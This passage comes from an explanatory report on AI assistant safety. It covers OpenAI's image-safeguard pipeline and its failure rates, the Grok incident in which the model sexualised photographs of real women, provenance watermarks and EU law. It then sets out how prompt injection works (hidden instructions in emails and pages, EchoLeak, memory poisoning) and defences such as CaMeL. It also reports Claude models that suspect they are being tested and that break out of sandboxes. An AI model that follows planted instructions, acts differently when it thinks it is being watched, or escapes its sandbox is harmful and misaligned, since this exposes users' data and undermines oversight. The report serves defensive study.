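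Developers of a fixed library could get around this by designing a chart component that requires a source for every value and shows the link when the user taps the bar. The linked page might still not support the number, as happens with citations in text, but the reader would at least know which page to check.

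## Safeguards on generated images, video and sound

A generated picture can harm someone who never used the assistant, such as a woman whose holiday photograph a stranger has altered. Companies therefore check media requests before and after the generator runs. Many also mark the file so that other people can find out where it came from.

### The order of the checks

OpenAI describes its checks in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026. A system card is a developer's published report on a product's tests and safeguards. A request to edit an uploaded photograph goes through the following stages.

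1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's rules and refuses it if it breaks them. Nothing has reached the image generator yet.
2. A monitor, which is a separate model trained on images, text and the rules, inspects the written instruction and the uploaded photograph. It can stop the request here.
3. The generator makes the picture.
4. The monitor inspects the picture, and the user sees it only if it passes.
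5. The file that reaches the user carries two provenance marks, one in its metadata and one in the picture itself.

In a later stage for biological risks, reasoning models and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse over time, and OpenAI can suspend an account.

In step 2 the monitor checks the photograph and the instruction together, because two harmless inputs can make a harmful request. A photograph of a colleague at her desk is harmless, and "put her in a bikini" could refer to a cartoon animal, but together they request a picture of a real woman in a bikini. OpenAI's April card, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, lists checks on the text, uploaded pictures and the result, but not this combined analysis.

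Uploaded photographs became a larger concern when ChatGPT began generating images natively. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) warned that the new model posed risks that DALL-E had not. The first it listed was the ability to turn one image into another.

Each check works with different information.

| Check | What it can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's refusal | The conversation, including any purpose the user has mentioned | The picture, which doesn't exist yet |
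| Check on the instruction | The exact words that the generator will receive | Anything the orchestrator left out |
| Check on uploaded pictures | Faces, documents and other visible content | Whether the people shown have agreed |
| Check on the finished file | What the generator actually drew, including things nobody asked for | Why the user wanted it |
| Provenance mark | A signal that can stay with the file after it leaves the assistant | Any judgement about whether the picture is harmful |

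### A poster that sends a colleague to the quay too early

Information gets lost between these checks. Suppose a user planning a harmless prank tells the assistant that Dana always reads the ferry times off the office noticeboard, and that it would be funny if she reached the quay an hour early. The user then asks for a poster that lists every departure an hour earlier than the real time. The orchestrator rewrites this as an instruction for a navy and cream poster titled "Ferries from Oban", with boats at 06:30, 11:15 and 17:40, and leaves out the prank and the fact that the times are false.

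The conversation shows that the timetable is a joke, but the instruction sent to the image generator doesn't mention this. A monitor checking either the instruction or the finished poster would detect only an ordinary timetable. Better image recognition wouldn't help, because nothing in the picture looks wrong. Only the language model that held the conversation has the context to decline, or to suggest printing "April fool" at the bottom.

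OpenAI says its monitor checks all text and images that go into the generation tool. This suggests that the monitor checks the rewritten instruction, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the card whether the monitor also receives the earlier conversation.

Information can also be lost on the way back from the generator to the orchestrator. Some systems return only a reference to the file, so if the generator adds the ferry company's logo, the orchestrator may not detect it. The monitor would detect the logo but would have no information about whether the user works for the company.

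A developer could give the monitor the whole conversation, but this would use more tokens for every picture and send more private text through another model. The monitor would still fail if the user explained the joke in one chat and ordered the poster in another, or took the times to a different company's generator. Research has found that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own.

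### How many forbidden images get through

OpenAI tested the whole sequence on prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. The table gives the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in that release. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Share of forbidden results that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
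| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 5% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 4% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 5% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

Overall, the checks stopped about 95% of the results that OpenAI counts as unsafe. The other Images 2.5 model, Flare, showed forbidden pictures for 1.41% of prompts, and Images 2.0 did so for 1.64%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and Images 2.0 on this measure, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

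Sexual prompts rarely led to a safe picture, so protection depended almost entirely on blocking. The percentages are consistent with one forbidden picture getting through in 193 prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate of forbidden pictures could be close to zero or nearly 3%.

The checks did worst on prompts about wrongdoing, possibly because a picture made to deceive someone often looks ordinary, as Dana's poster does. The percentages for this category are consistent with 245 prompts, with 25 blocked and seven forbidden pictures shown.

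The test doesn't show which check stopped each request, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether one check stops most of them. Like OpenAI's earlier test of the thinking mode, it also can't measure how often harmless requests are wrongly blocked. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for Images 2.6, which ChatGPT now uses, so these rates are for the September version.

Most of OpenAI's users are not trying to break the rules, but Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that users make 4 billion images a week. If one request in 10,000 (an invented figure) were as adversarial as OpenAI's test prompts, and 1.09% of those succeeded, about 4,400 forbidden images would get through every week.

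### Grok and photographs of real people

Far more images got past the safeguards at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In late December 2025, xAI's social network, X, let users edit posted pictures using Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok published the results under the original posts.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. From this sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not have the prompts, so its estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented people.

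On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make images there, but the limit did not change what Grok would draw. Five days later, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reported in February that Grok still produced sexualised pictures in some of its reporters' tests, even when they had told it that the person did not consent. Grok had been told about the lack of consent in those tests, so preserving the context of a conversation does not prevent such pictures if the model doesn't act on it.

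Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. The EU then amended its AI law to ban some of these images.

### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

Provenance marks do not prevent any of this, but they help a newspaper, a social network or the person in the picture find out later that an AI tool was involved. OpenAI uses two kinds, which fail in different ways.

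*Signed metadata* is a record attached to the file. The tool that makes a picture records its own identity and the time it processed the file, and adds a cryptographic signature. Anyone with the right software can check that a trusted company issued the record. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the records are also called Content Credentials. Camera makers and news organizations also use them for real photographs.

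An *invisible watermark* is a signal within the content itself that a detector can find but people can't notice. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, puts one into the pixels of a picture or the sound of a recording. A watermark carries much less information than a signed record.

| | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Attached to the file | In the pixels or the sound |
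| What it can convey | The tool, the time and the file's history | That a supported tool probably processed the content |
| What can remove it | A screenshot, resizing, a change of format, or an upload to a site that discards metadata | Heavy cropping, strong compression, added noise or extensive editing |
| OpenAI's use | Images and PDFs | Images and audio |

OpenAI has attached metadata to its images since 2024. It announced watermarks for images in May 2026 and for audio at the end of July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a watermark is meant to remain if the metadata is lost. The company also runs a page where anyone can check a file.

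A negative result from that page is weak evidence that a file was made without AI. The picture might come from another company's generator, predate the marks, or have lost them when someone edited it. A recording might be too short for the check, since OpenAI says clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally work best.

A positive result is also easy to misread. If someone asks ChatGPT to brighten a real photograph of a flood, the new file can carry both marks. The marks do not show how much the tool changed, who used it or whether the caption is true.

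Marks may even be lost when a user uploads an image to an assistant. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user describes uploading a picture in which OpenAI's checking page had detected both marks. The copy available in the chat seemed to contain only the basic parts of an image file, without the metadata. If this single, unconfirmed report is right, the language model could not read the signed record of a picture that OpenAI itself had made, and it might give the wrong answer when asked whether the picture was AI-generated.

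OpenAI says SynthID can withstand common changes such as light edits and screenshots. The company's help page gives detection rates for text, which uses a different watermark, but none for images or audio.

### Do animated GIFs carry the marks?

Animated GIFs probably carry both marks, at least when they leave ChatGPT. OpenAI lists GIF among the image formats that carry the marks and says that images generated with ChatGPT include them. But it doesn't mention Images 2.6, the version that introduced animation, on that page, and it warns that coverage can vary by model, file type and export method.

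The watermark may not survive in these animations. According to Mediasat, Images 2.6 generates a sheet of frames, which then loop as an animation. If OpenAI watermarks the sheet, the watermark has to survive both being cut into frames and conversion to GIF, which allows only 256 colours per frame. If OpenAI watermarks the frames after cutting them, the watermark only has to survive the conversion. Neither page has information on which method OpenAI uses.

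TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life* describes sending a GIF from ChatGPT directly to X, LinkedIn or Reddit. Some social networks convert GIFs into video to save space. OpenAI's public page checks images, audio and PDFs but not video, so a viewer who saved the converted clip could not check it there.

### The EU's marking rules

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies that provide generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that day, and older systems have until 2 December 2026 to comply. ChatGPT Images 2.6 came out in November, so it had to comply at once if regulators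 regard it as a new system rather than an update to an old one.

People looking at a picture cannot see a machine-readable mark, so they need a different kind of notice. Organizations must disclose when they use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people, places or events), and when they publish AI-written text on matters of public interest. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the December extension does not apply to the duty to disclose deepfakes. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, though the Commission recommends it where technically feasible.

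The duty to mark text is harder to meet because text has no pixels to hide a signal in. OpenAI now watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU by influencing word choice.

1. At each step, the language model gives every possible next token a probability.
2. The watermarking system makes several altered versions of these probabilities, each favouring different tokens. Averaged together, they equal the originals.
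3. A secret key selects one version, and the model picks its next token at random from that.
4. A detector with the same key tests whether the finished text follows the pattern more often than chance would explain.

OpenAI measured detection on answers to 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. It set the detector so that 1% of unmarked texts would test positive by mistake. At the signal's ordinary strength, the detector recognized 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI strengthened the signal in the test for languages where detection was below 60%.

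Suppose a Romanian university checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 carry the mark. At the ordinary rate, the detector would find 42 of the marked essays, miss 58, and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about one in six flagged essays would not carry the mark. Marks are even harder to detect in short answers, code and close paraphrases. The EU's voluntary code of practice does not require marks on code or on text shorter than 200 tokens.

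### The ban on AI-generated intimate images

From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans certain AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission had not proposed this, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament both added such bans in March 2026. The law came into force on 27 July, but Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* and the Slovenian regulator give the December date for the bans.

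The wording, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers realistic images, video and audio. The material must show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to its creation. A company may not offer a system in the EU in either of two situations:

- The system's purpose is to produce such material.
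- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

A general assistant falls under the second description, so its legality depends on its safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests several in its explanatory text, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and ways for people to report abuse. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The text gives no maximum failure rate, so a company that reported one failure in 193 hostile prompts, the rate OpenAI's figures imply, could argue that its safeguards are adequate, and a regulator could disagree.

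According to the explanatory text, the ban doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible and the activity isn't sexually explicit. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made probably fall outside the ban, though other laws may apply. The ban also doesn't cover edits that don't increase exposure, such as changing the background of an existing nude photograph.

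The ban covers use as well as supply, but only by a "deployer" who sets out to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes such material at home from a neighbour's photograph would therefore mainly be subject to other laws, such as national criminal law, while the company that supplied the tool could breach the ban.

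## Hostile instructions in retrieved content

In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user puts text in a web page, an email or a file that the assistant will read, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The user is usually the victim, whereas the safeguards on generated media are mostly designed to catch misuse by the user. A page of false claims can also mislead an assistant, but a prompt injection can make it take actions, such as searching the user's mail.

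### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The ferry company's page enters the context window as part of a single sequence of tokens, along with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The software adds markers to show which tokens are the user's message and which are the result of a tool call. But the markers are tokens too, and how much weight the model gives them depends on its training. Nothing in the network stops text inside a tool result from influencing the next action, and the model couldn't use the timetable to plan anything if the text had no influence.

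Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. Willison knows of no reliable way to separate instructions from other text in a language model.

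Training the model to ignore every instruction in retrieved text wouldn't work either, because users often want it to follow one. "Do what the plumber asks in his email" is a reasonable but risky request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action up to the retrieved content.

At first, researchers mainly studied users who typed hostile instructions to get around a chatbot's rules. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described an indirect attack, in which the attacker doesn't use the chatbot but plants text where it is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Its sidebar could read the page open in the user's browser, including text the user couldn't see. They warned of stolen data, fraudulent links, distorted summaries,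 and emails that spread the instruction from one person's assistant to the next.

### Three conditions for serious harm

The damage from a hostile instruction depends on what the assistant can do after reading it. Serious harm generally needs three things together: content from an untrusted source, access to private data or to powers such as making payments, and a way to send information out or to act. Willison calls a close version of this combination the "lethal trifecta". Taking away any one of them limits the damage.

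| Missing condition | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | An assistant that reads only notes the user wrote | Nothing through the content, unless the attacker can change the notes |
| Private data or powers | A web search in a new chat with no connected accounts | Distort the answer |
| A way to send or act | An assistant that summarizes the inbox and shows the result only to the user | Distort the summary |

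Hidden instructions can do serious harm by distorting a chatbot's answer. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a Connecticut lawsuit in which a man representing himself hid white text in his court filings, asking any AI system that read them to side with him. The court discovered the text and took away his right to file electronically. It said it didn't use AI to review filings, but a lawyer on the other side might well have asked an AI assistant to summarize them.

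EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, met all three conditions. Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. Smith writes that a single email could make Copilot leak sensitive data, even if the recipient never opened the message or clicked on anything. The usual advice not to open suspicious emails would not have helped, because Copilot read them itself. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Biała czcionka na białym tle pułapką na prawnika*.

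An assistant with a memory can also carry an injection into later conversations. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* explains that an attacker can plant a false fact or an instruction once and the assistant may act on it weeks later. By then the original page is no longer in the conversation, so the user is unlikely to connect it with the error. So far, mainly security researchers have demonstrated this, and attackers do not use it widely.

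### How AgentDojo measures a defence

Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications for office work, team chat, travel booking and banking. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, wrote 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. They paired every task with every attacker's goal in the same application:

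40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere in the data that the assistant reads while it does the task. The benchmark produces three measures:

- the share of tasks the assistant completes when nobody attacks it
- the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task, without harmful side effects, despite the attack
- the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

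Ordinary software checks the final state of the simulated application, for instance whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because a successful injection might work on it too.

The first two measures matter because an assistant can look secure just because it is bad at completing tasks. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task too. Even without an attack, the best model completed fewer than 66% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing assistants in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector lowered this to 8%. Those models are now old, but the benchmark is still in use.

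### Training and filters

A developer can train a model on examples in which a tool result contains a hostile instruction, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This training doesn't inconvenience the user and works in any kind of conversation. Most of the improvement described below for Claude comes from Anthropic training the models to resist such instructions, though the company doesn't separate the effect of each training method.

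Software can also help the model tell untrusted text from the rest. Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A simpler method repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. *CapLite* (2026) tested this method on AgentDojo with eight small models, and attackers still succeeded in 969 of 7,432 cases, or 13%. The models completed 48% of tasks without an attack and 40% with one.

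Another option is to check the retrieved text before the model acts on it. A classifier looks for instructions aimed at an assistant and removes them or stops the task. These classifiers resemble those that make Claude switch models, but they look for attempts to take control instead of dangerous subjects. This is difficult because ordinary pages contain many instructions. "Passengers must show photo ID" is an instruction to people, and an article about prompt injection may quote a hostile text to warn readers.

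Filters can do extremely well on the AgentDojo benchmark. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that attackers succeeded in 54.5% of cases without a defence and in none when GPT-4.1 screened the content first. But many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the text after a failure. Ma and colleagues found that one classifier blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini assistant, but the success rate reached 28% when the attacks were adaptive.

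Anthropic tested its safeguards for Claude in a web browser using an adaptive attacker, which made 100 attempts in each simulated environment. With no extra safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, its top model of late 2025. The original safeguards lowered that rate only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. These are shares of individual attacks, so a persistent attacker would have a better than 1.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

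### Asking the user first

An assistant can ask the user to confirm before it sends an email or buys a ticket, but this helps only if the question includes the detail that an attacker would change. If an attacker has replaced Dana's address, the user can't tell from "Send the ferry booking to Dana?" but might notice if the question showed the full address.

People also stop reading confirmation requests when they see too many. Willison worries about users who approve everything out of habit, and he points to the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was tired from jet lag. If an expert can make that mistake, an application shouldn't count on users to check every request carefully. It makes more sense to keep confirmations for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

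### Limiting what can leave

If an injection succeeds, the application can still stop private data from getting out. Data can leave in an email, but also in a web address, because the server that receives a request also receives the full address. The application can therefore refuse to load addresses that the model composed, or restrict requests to approved sites. Like a sandbox, these limits don't stop data from leaving through a tool that can send messages.

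OpenAI's Atlas browser, launched in October 2025, let users run the assistant while logged out of their accounts, so a hostile page could not misuse an open mailbox. In February 2026 the company introduced Lockdown Mode for people at high risk of attack, which limited ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of pages. Requests for those copies stayed inside OpenAI's network, so data placed in a web address could not reach an attacker's server. Stored copies can be out of date, however, so a ferry timetable might not show that morning's cancellation.

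Meta turned the three conditions into a rule for developers, the Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) covered in *Prompt injection* that November. Within one session, an assistant may have at most two of these: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise it.

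The rule is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to recognize an attack. However, many people want an assistant to read incoming mail, look something up in their files and send a reply, which takes all three. Memory also weakens the boundary between sessions, because an instruction planted during a harmless web search could reach a later session that has access to the user's files, unless the application treats the stored memory as untrusted too.

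### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

A more ambitious defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a privileged model that takes the user's request and calls tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a gap in this design and proposed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close it. Even when the privileged model chooses the right action, the quarantined model might supply the wrong data for it. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, hostile text in the meeting notes could replace Bob's address with the attacker's, and the assistant would email the document to the attacker.

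Suppose a user types "Find Dana's address in my last email and send her my ferry booking". In CaMeL, the privileged model would write a program along these lines:

```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find Dana's email address", email, output=EmailAddress)
booking = get_booking("ferry")
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Ferry booking", body=booking)
```

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole program before anything opens the email, so no text in the email can add a step to it.
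2. CaMeL's *interpreter*, the software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email. It tags the value `email` with its source and with the people who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. A hostile instruction can make it return the wrong address, but it has no tools with which to do anything else.
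4. The interpreter stores the result as `address` and records that it came from the email. Any value calculated from an untrusted one counts as untrusted too.
5. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a short function written in advance. The function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.
6. If the address is already in the user's contacts, the policy can allow the email. If not, the application can show the user the address and ask.

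In the ordinary loop, one model would read the email and then decide what to call next, so hostile text could lead it to forward the whole inbox. Programmatic tool calling reduces this risk only if the program prints none of the hostile text. CaMeL makes the separation strict and doesn't rely on either model to recognize an attack.

The design also has a privacy benefit. Reading an address out of an email is much easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the large privileged model would then receive the request but not the email.

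### What CaMeL leaves open, and what it costs

CaMeL controls where data goes, but it can't ensure that the data is accurate. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, hostile text on the page can still corrupt the summary. The interpreter will label the summary as untrusted. A policy can use that label, but the reader can't tell from it what is wrong with the summary.

CaMeL's protection also depends on its policies, so someone has to decide which addresses to trust, who may read a booking, and how to handle new tools. Stricter policies mean more questions for users, who may again approve actions carelessly. Willison thinks CaMeL is the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but he is nervous about any system that asks ordinary users to think about security policies.

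Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, as quoted by Willison. This security claim has to be read together with the tasks that an assistant can still complete. Like any model that calls tools from code, CaMeL's privileged model needs a description of what each tool returns, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating assistants, found that adding full descriptions of the return formats was necessary for reasonable usefulness, as it had been in the original evaluation. Developers can write these descriptions once for a fixed set of tools, but this is less practical for an assistant that connects to any service the user chooses.

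*ToolFence* (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo and found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple prompts and filters, because it writes a longer program than an ordinary tool call requires.

Open-ended requests are a more serious problem. If a user says "do what the plumber asks in his email", the privileged model can't write the steps without learning what the plumber wants, and letting it read the email would remove the protection. The user could read the email and make a more specific request, but then the assistant would save them very little work. Ma and colleagues found these kinds of request the most vulnerable to attack, and CaMeL either can't fully help with them or has to ask the user.

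CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. For example, an assistant might compare ten hotels before a policy blocks the booking because nobody approved it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. It works out every path the program could take and tests each against rules such as "nothing calls the payment tool before the approval tool". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program. This saves time on plans that would be blocked later, but the check can reject some safe programs because it treats loops approximately.

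### Designs for narrower tasks

Other designs gain security by limiting what the assistant can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers from organizations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich. The paper's patterns deliberately stop an assistant from taking on arbitrary tasks. An assistant that can only look up a booking and change its date has few powers for an attacker to misuse, whatever it reads.

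*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) takes this further for repetitive office work such as processing invoices. A language model writes a program once, software tests it, and from then on the program runs without a model deciding what happens next. If a step requires understanding language, the program can call a model to fill in fixed fields. This method completed 96% of 400 function-calling tasks, and after about 17 uses it had used fewer tokens than calling a model each time.

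Most of the team works for a company that develops this kind of system. An invoice program is also very different from ChatGPT, and people rarely ask a chatbot for exactly the same thing 17 times. The approach could still suit parts of a public assistant that never change, such as the steps for cancelling a subscription.

### Attack rates in 2026

Published attack rates differ widely because the tests give attackers different numbers of attempts and different systems to attack. VentureBeat summarized the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards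 and 57.1% of the time with them.

The same model was therefore safe in one setting and easy to attack in another. If each attempt on the screen-operating version had an independent 17.8% chance of success, practically every attacker would succeed within 200 tries. Only 78.6% did, which suggests that every attack failed in some test scenarios, while attacks succeeded easily in others. An average hides this difference, which matters to a developer whose product resembles one of the weak scenarios.

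Later models did much better. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of several companies' models, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
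| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Because the benchmark compares different companies' models, it presumably tests them without the extra safeguards in each company's products. The number of attempts doesn't show how much an attacker learned from each failure, so these rates can't be compared with the results of the adaptive browser test of Opus 4.5. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 models in ChatGPT, and the older model's rate may not apply to them.

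Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is much better than Opus 4.5's browser results. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Real attackers can also choose pages and methods that the testers did not consider.

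Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, with the extra production safeguards switched off. Anthropic also says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, so the injection tests aren't enough to establish how it handles hostile requests in general.

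Tests may also become harder to interpret. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Both wrote more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that resists injections on a web page because the page looks like a test might do worse on an ordinary page.

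### Better training or guarantees by design?

The case for training is that it protects assistants as people use them, with open-ended requests and unfamiliar websites. Nobody has to write a policy for each tool, and the user gets the same answers as before. The rates have also fallen quickly, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark.

Willison objects that a defence which stops 99% of attacks still fails, because attackers look for the 1% that work and can then reuse them. Even a small success rate adds up across a public service. If a million hostile pages reached Opus 5 and the single-attempt success rate of 0.2% applied to each, about 2,000 attacks would work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

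Supporters of training can answer that developers don't have to rely on the model alone. Filters, limits on outgoing data and confirmation can each stop some of the 2,000, and an attacker who needs many attempts gives the company time to notice. This is a fair reply if the layers fail for different reasons, but a weaker one if the same well-written text can fool both the model and the classifier, since both are language models reading the same words.

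They can also point out that CaMeL's guarantee covers only what its policies cover. A policy that allows documents to be sent to anyone in the user's contacts won't stop an attack that sends one to the wrong contact. And if the user approves a strange address without reading it, the interpreter will send the email. For many everyday requests, such as comparing hotels or summarizing the news, the main danger is a distorted answer, which CaMeL doesn't prevent.

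Supporters of the design approach reply that people can at least find a mistake in a policy. Developers can read the rule, see that it trusts all contacts and change it, and the correction holds for every later email, however cleverly the attacker writes. Nobody can correct a trained model in that way, and its resistance may change with the next version. Adaptive tests by Ma and colleagues give this side some support. They found that most of the ten defences they tested were insecure or made the assistant much less useful, but that some did provide protection, especially those that restricted what the assistant could do.

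For an assistant that only searches and answers, training is probably the better choice, because strict separation would have major drawbacks and leave the main risk in place. The case for separation is stronger once the assistant can send private data, spend money or delete files. Those actions go through a few tools, so a developer can write careful policies for them without planning the rest of the conversation in advance. A rule that asks for confirmation whenever an address comes from untrusted text and isn't in the user's contacts would interrupt the ferry request at most once.

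## Errors between components and tests of the whole system

An assistant can also go wrong when nobody attacks it and each component works nearly all the time. Suppose a request takes six steps and each step succeeds 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886

so about one request in nine goes wrong somewhere.

### Why errors cluster

Errors in an assistant are usually not independent, because some requests are hard at every step. Suppose a tenth of requests are hard, and each step succeeds 85% of the time on those and 99.4% of the time on the rest. The average for each step is still 98%, and the share of requests without an error rises slightly, to 91%. But only 38% of the hard requests get through all six steps without an error, compared with 97% of the easy ones. Someone who mostly asks hard questions will therefore see errors much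 more often than the average user.

Coding agents show this kind of clustering. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs for tool calls that rested on false assumptions about the agent's environment, and found at least one in 43.9% of them. If such calls were spread at random over runs of equal length, the affected runs would contain about 1.3 each. Instead, they averaged 3.1 when the agent solved its task and 5.3 when it didn't. Part of the excess over 1.3 may come from long runs, which offer more chances for error.

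An early mistake also makes a wrong answer more likely. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured this by using software to alter the first tool call of each run after the model had written it. The software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days off. The model then continued with the result of the altered call, such as the weather for the wrong city.

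Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven older models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% without tampering to 74.5% with it. In runs where every call passed the tools' format checks, the rise was 44.7 points. The models did badly even without tampering, partly because their instructions left out the format of each tool's arguments.

### Checks and retries

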